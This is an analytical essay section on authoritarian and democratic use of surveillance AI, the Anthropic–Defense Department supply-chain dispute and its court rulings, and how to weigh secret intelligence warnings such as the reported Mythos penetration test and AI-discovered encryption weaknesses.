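The timing of purchases is evidence that the demand comes from the buyers. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. There was no similar increase in the years just before or after. Mature democracies did not show the pattern, and neither did imports of American surveillance AI or of China's other advanced technologies. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, which suggests that these governments were buying several means of control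 at once.

This result is only suggestive. It missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, and only just met it when the economists added more controls. Their measure of unrest included official investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. The data are also annual, so they can't show whether a purchase came before or after a protest in the same year.

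The claim that surveillance AI changes how governments rule has the weakest support. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese systems during unrest later had less fair elections, according to an index of electoral quality. But the comparison covered only 46 countries, and the economists say the purchases and the worse elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. Imports of American systems were associated with a similar but less certain decline, so the pattern may not be specific to Chinese technology.

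They also found that only one of the 21 heavier importers later became an established democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter importers. This difference could be due to chance. If the six changes were spread at random among the 44 countries, the heavier importers would have one or none about 11% of the time. On this evidence, Chinese surveillance AI mostly goes to governments that already want it, and may help them stay in power.

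### Repression across borders

Governments also use digital tools against critics who have moved abroad. The National Intelligence Council described Chinese harassment of Tibetans, Uyghurs and Hong Kong democracy activists on social media. In May 2022 activists in France said they often received threatening messages.

The council's most detailed case comes from a US indictment. Between at least 2019 and 2020, Chinese intelligence officers allegedly worked with an employee of a US technology company in China to sabotage online meetings about the Tiananmen Square massacre. They also obtained the names and internet addresses of users overseas. Officers in China then threatened some of these users through their relatives there.

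Countries other than China are also involved. The United Arab Emirates hired former American intelligence employees between 2016 and 2019 to build tools for hacking activists, journalists and rival governments. The council also cited an analysis that identified the Emirates as one of ten countries using the spyware Pegasus against such targets. After the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in 2018, the targets included his associates and the Turkish prosecutor investigating the murder.

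None of these operations is known to have relied on AI. The council expected that to change, and warned that governments might post fake nude images of women who criticise them. There are a few documented cases of AI in this kind of repression. In October 2023 Canada's foreign ministry said that a network it connected with China had posted thousands of comments on Canadian politicians' social media accounts, claiming that a critic of the Communist Party living in Canada had accused the politicians of crimes. The network also posted videos of the critic that were probably deepfakes. The ministry thought the aim might be to make politicians avoid the critic, which would silence the critic without a direct threat.

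In 2025, OpenAI found requests that included one for a system to track the travel of people connected with Uyghurs. The requests show an interest in automating such work, but they do not show that a working system followed anyone abroad, and threatening people through their relatives does not require AI.

### Democracies as buyers and users

A common objection to the agencies' warnings is that democracies do the same things. The National Intelligence Council partly agreed, writing that several backsliding democracies "and at least one liberal democracy" had used digital tools to try to shape public opinion and spy on political opponents. Redactions hide which liberal democracy it meant.

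Researchers found that spyware had infected the phones of two journalists and a human rights defender in Mexico between 2019 and 2021, although the president had promised in 2019 that such spying would end.

Democracies also buy a lot of surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues found that mature democracies had imported an average of 18.2 systems each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Mature democracies tend to be richer, and many of the systems may be used to monitor airports or shops. But the governments buying most are democratic, so not every purchase should be treated as a step towards authoritarian rule.

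In the United States, agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers. The civil liberties groups American Civil Liberties Union and Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a court filing, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. AI can search such data for patterns in people's movements, speech and contacts. The groups also cited a November 2025 Associated Press report that the Border Patrol was monitoring American drivers and detaining people whose travel patterns looked "suspicious".

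### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The groups filed their brief in a case about how far an AI company may restrict a democratic government's use of its product. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Defense Department told Anthropic in late 2025 to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

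On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk or might force it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation the same day and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

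Anthropic's chief executive argued in a public letter explaining the company's position that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). A record of where somebody parked may reveal little, but AI can combine millions of such records into a detailed picture of a person's life. Amodei said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person.

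In response to Anthropic's fears, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to phone the company for an exception. Michael also worried that Anthropic could change or disable Claude during a military operation.

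Outside supporters defended the department on democratic grounds. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote in an institute statement that a company deeply involved in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. This objection is serious even for people who agree with Anthropic's two limits, because another company might impose limits they dislike.

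The department and Anthropic seemed to agree on what the military should not do, but they meant different things by "mass surveillance". If an agency buys location data on millions of Americans and uses AI to identify them, the department may regard that as lawful analysis, while Amodei would call it mass surveillance. A promise to obey the law therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement. The department could have avoided giving a private company a veto by choosing another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The court cases concerned the much harsher step of declaring the company a security risk.

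Two federal courts have reached different results under different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
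| Decision | For Anthropic, on most claims | For the department, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The company could therefore enforce its usage limits only through the contract. Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here." News reports in April said the NSA was using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

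The appeals court was less concerned with Anthropic's motives, and its majority said the 2018 law it applied "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that the company had no remote switch but noted that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Both rulings remained in effect.

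On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably do so.

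### Do courts, legislatures and the press make the difference?

Defenders of democracies reply that the same camera or software does less harm where judges can forbid its use, legislators can change the law and journalists can expose abuse. The Anthropic dispute gives this some support. The company publicly refused a government demand, sued the president's administration and won in one court, which no Chinese company could expect to do.

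But the cases concerned contracts, fair procedure and free speech, so neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the department from using another company's model for that purpose, whereas a law could. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's terms and risking the label.

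American courts have set some limits on how police track people's movements. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. In 2021 an appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to record people's movements across the city, although police had already ended the programme. But agencies can buy similar location data from brokers, and The New York Times reported in 2021 that military intelligence analysts had searched such data without warrants.

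In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but it never became law. In March 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology still described the purchases as legal. Reporters had exposed the practice years earlier, but it continued.

Elections can bring abuses to light, but too late to protect people whose phones the authorities have already searched. After Polish voters removed their government in 2023, the new government told parliament that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Such a disclosure is much less likely where the ruling party can't lose.

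The reply is weakest for secret surveillance, because people usually need to show that a programme affected them before they can challenge it in an American court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government was intercepting their calls, because they could not show that it was. In 2021 an appeals court ended the Wikimedia Foundation's challenge to NSA surveillance. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had evidence that the agency was copying its communications, but the court ruled that the case could not continue without exposing state secrets.

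## Warnings whose evidence is secret

Secrecy also makes it hard to check what intelligence agencies say about threats. In June 2026 a senator reported that an AI model had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. In December two AI companies announced weaknesses in widely used encryption but would not name the algorithms. Outsiders could not examine the evidence for either claim, but the encryption claim is much better supported, because the companies reported their own discoveries in writing and Britain's cyber agency confirmed a valid discovery. The senator was repeating what a general had told him about a test.

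### What readers have to assume

Anyone who believes a warning without seeing the evidence is accepting four things:

1. The agency knows something that outsiders don't.
2. Its analysts have judged that information competently.
3. Nobody has bent the result to suit the agency, its political masters or its suppliers.
4. The published text matches the secret judgment.

A reader who is 90% sure of each of the four conditions, and treats them as independent, should be about 66% sure that all four hold. If one fails, the warning may still be true, since a biased agency can be right, but the agency's word alone is then a poor reason to believe it.

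It is usually safe to assume that an intelligence agency knows more than the public, for example when it has intercepted a general's orders. Its advantage is smaller on AI, because private companies build the most capable models and are often the first to see what those models can do. The NSA, for instance, learned about encryption weaknesses from the companies. When the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned in June 2026 that frontier models would transform hacking, they cited no classified source, so readers had little reason to trust them more than other well-informed experts.

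### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had been told this by General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI*, Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before their release.

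Warner was describing a controlled exercise, in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. The Economist quoted the remark in an article that Tom's Hardware dates to 14 June, and others soon changed its meaning. Security Affairs' headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, replaced "our classified systems" with the NSA's. Social media users then wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

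No government agency had publicly confirmed the claim that Mythos broke into almost all US classified systems when the story spread, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The NSA did not say what the testers had found. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* cites an Associated Press interview with an unnamed US official, who said only that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours. Finding a flaw is easier than using it to break in, so the official's account supports the claim that Mythos worked quickly, but not that it entered almost every system.

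Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, later said it would be "a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out such caveats.

Those conditions could change what the result means. Classified networks are usually separate from the public internet, so the testers may have had to start the model inside one or give it a password. "Almost all" might refer to every classified system in the government or to a dozen that the testers picked. There is also no published comparison with human testers, who might have got into the same systems in a few weeks. If so, the test would show that AI is fast and that the systems were weak.

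The claim is plausible. An earlier version of Mythos had already broken into a simulated company network in British government tests. Rudd's reported remark was also embarrassing for the NSA, which helps to protect classified networks, and officials seldom invent their own failures. The public evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that Mythos quickly found serious weaknesses in some classified systems during a test.

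The day after the hearing, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. According to CyberScoop, a threat report from Amazon had persuaded the administration to restrict Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, though some coverage treated Warner's remark as an explanation for the order. The order also cut off the AI Security Institute's access, although it was one of the few outside bodies able to test how capable Mythos was.

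### The encryption findings of December 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. In the widely used RSA method, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but finding the primes from their product would take far too long. Other methods rely on a different problem involving elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so the American standards institute, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics.

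On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release that day, the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" and told owners of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum standards. Schneier (2026) quoted this release with surprise in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

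The two texts sound contradictory because they are written for different readers. Foreign governments already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A bank payment is of little interest to them after a week, but a submarine's design may have to stay secret for 30 years.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. They said they would move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, instead of taking several more years.

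Many people confused these findings with a paper Anthropic published on 30 November about a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found that attack impractical. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the secret discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery "new" and "valid", but said there was no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

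Experts tried to work out which algorithms the companies had weakened. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the NSA's list of methods to find and replace that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred larger curves and RSA keys in earlier guidance. If the NSA would have written the same list without any discovery, the list is weak evidence of what the companies found.

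Other clues came from people with unnamed sources or private briefings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA.

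The word "broken" can mislead, because cryptographers call a method broken when an attack on it would take much less work than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry out the attack. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose a new attack needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 270 million times fewer. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Cryptographers would rightly call the curve broken and start replacing it, because attacks tend to improve, but nobody could use the attack to read messages yet.

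*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a more worrying account, in which the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they were right, a rich company or a state could carry out an attack. VandeHei did not name the sources, and neither the companies nor the agencies have published an estimate of the cost.

### Why the encryption claim is better supported

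| | Mythos claim | Encryption claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | A senator, repeating a general | The companies that made the discoveries |
| Form | A spoken remark | Written statements |
| Confirmation | None from an agency; a narrower account from an unnamed official | US agencies and Britain's NCSC |
| Action that fits the claim | An export order, reportedly for another reason | Companies brought forward costly work on their own systems |
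| Main unknowns | Which systems, and what access the model had at the start | Which algorithms, and how much weaker they are |

The confirmations of the encryption claim are not fully independent. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and did not say whether British mathematicians had checked it. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had worked separately, but did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, several of them rivals, had endorsed a faster move to the new standards. The companies could support that policy without having seen any proof of the encryption claim.

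Making a false mathematical claim would also be risky. Once the companies publish their methods, any competent cryptographer can check them, so a fabricated result would probably ruin the researchers' reputations within a few years. The NSA, by contrast, may never publish its test of Mythos, and nobody outside the agency could repeat it.

There is therefore good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but poor evidence of how serious they are. Official timetables also differ. The NSA wants to speed up the replacement on its most sensitive networks, while the NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Hurst argues that organisations don't need to identify the weakened algorithm before acting, since they already had to replace the old methods. Soghoian warns that a rushed replacement could knock important systems offline. Operators can sensibly start sooner,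 provided they still carry out the tests.

### Who gains from a warning

Agencies can gain money and powers by making frightening claims. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An agency with that role benefits if people think unreleased models are dangerous.

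The reported request for a pause raises the same problem. According to Faisal's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The agency disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the NSA did make the request, it must have taken the findings seriously, but it would also have gained control over research that could reveal its own secrets.

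The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has a reason to keep weaknesses secret. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these and had been exploiting them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. But the warning is more believable because the agency told everyone to replace the weak methods, which will make some of its own eavesdropping harder.

Readers have reason to wonder whether the NSA can secretly break the replacements, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. But NIST chose the main post-quantum methods through an open international competition, and cryptographers outside the government have spent years trying to break them.

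The agencies also use the products they warn about. The NSA had access to Mythos through an Anthropic programme for selected partners, so it has reasons to value the model and to stay on good terms with Anthropic. AI companies can use a warning as advertising, because a model that finds flaws in the internet's encryption must be very capable.

Governments may also rely on a company's report about one model without checking whether other models can do the same things. Amazon's report led to the Fable 5 restrictions, but CyberScoop noted that older Anthropic models and open Chinese ones could already do what the report described. Even if Amazon's findings were accurate, they may have been a poor reason to single out one new model.

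Some of these motives lead to reassurance rather than alarm. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the December warnings, and the companies and the government wanted to calm people. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026), "The world is not ending." The agencies said they had reached their view of the threat "in consultation with these technology companies", whose products had created the problem. The reassurance therefore deserves at least as much caution as the warning.

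### Pressure on analysts

Political leaders can distort a judgment even if the agency has no stake in it. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, removed Michael Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy. The month before, the council had judged that Venezuela's government was not directing the activities of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed the opposite to justify deporting alleged members under a 1798 wartime law.

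Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics in Congress said she was punishing analysts for an unwelcome conclusion. The New York Times reported that her acting chief of staff had asked the council to rewrite the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president, but the council kept its main judgment.

The analysts resisted the pressure, and two of their leaders then lost their posts. The effect on later work is harder to detect, because readers can't tell from the published text whether an analyst softened a sentence to protect a career. The council helps prepare the annual threat assessment, so this problem affects the most carefully worded American warnings about AI.

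Political pressure could make intelligence agencies' assessments of AI too reassuring or too alarming. A government may prefer reassuring assessments if it wants its companies to lead the world, and alarming ones if it wants to restrict exports. Agreement from allied agencies is useful if they have done their own analysis, because they do not answer to the American president.

### Past warnings, wrong and right

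In October 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. It blamed poor sources and untested assumptions. One important source, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories.

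The commission found that political pressure had not changed analysts' judgments. Honest analysts who share an assumption can therefore make a serious mistake together, and secrecy keeps out the people most likely to question that assumption.

The public version was also worded more confidently than the secret one. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the published paper had dropped hedges such as "we judge" and had not identified the agencies that disagreed. Readers therefore could not tell from it that specialists at the Energy Department were among those who doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium.

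The agencies made a different mistake over "anomalous health incidents", often called Havana syndrome, in which American officials abroad reported headaches, dizziness and other symptoms. ODNI's 2024 threat assessment acknowledged that critical assumptions about the first cases in Cuba had shaped the agencies' thinking but "were not borne out" by later medical and technical analysis. It did not say what the assumptions were. Most agencies had by then concluded that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible, but in January 2025 two became more open to the possibility that a foreign power had developed a weapon that could cause such symptoms.

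The admission is a reason for both doubt and some trust. Even with secret evidence, the agencies relied on a mistaken idea for years, but they eventually tested it and published the correction.

Intelligence agencies have also been right when many outsiders were sceptical. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, which it did on 24 February 2022. But American officials also feared that Kyiv would fall within days. They were better at discovering Russia's plan than at predicting how well it would work. This suggests giving more weight to an agency's judgement of what a foreign government intends to do with AI than to its judgement of how powerful AI will become.

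### Signs that outsiders can check

An agency can often publish something checkable without revealing its sources, such as the internet addresses in the FBI's ARTEX alert. Researchers who discover a practical attack on encryption can demonstrate it by solving a published challenge problem, without explaining how. If the attack is only theoretical, they can publish a digital fingerprint of their proof, which reveals nothing now but would later show that they had not changed the document.

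Readers can also check a dated prediction. In *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, the NCSC warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Outsiders should be able to say by the end of 2028 whether it was right, provided the agency explains what counts as such an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have given a nearer date for replacing their encryption, and if they quietly miss it, readers will have reason to think the danger was less urgent than it sounded.

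Openly stated disagreement is another good sign. In 2024 ODNI wrote that five bodies favoured a natural origin for COVID-19, two favoured a laboratory incident and two were undecided. Readers could see that the agencies had considered the same question without forcing an answer. None of the official statements on encryption includes such a breakdown.

Confirmation is most valuable when it comes from a rival that did its own work and would have liked to find a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI only partly fit that description, because they made their announcement together. If Chinese cryptographers published the same weaknesses, or the Chinese government urgently replaced the same algorithms, that would be stronger evidence than another endorsement from an American ally.
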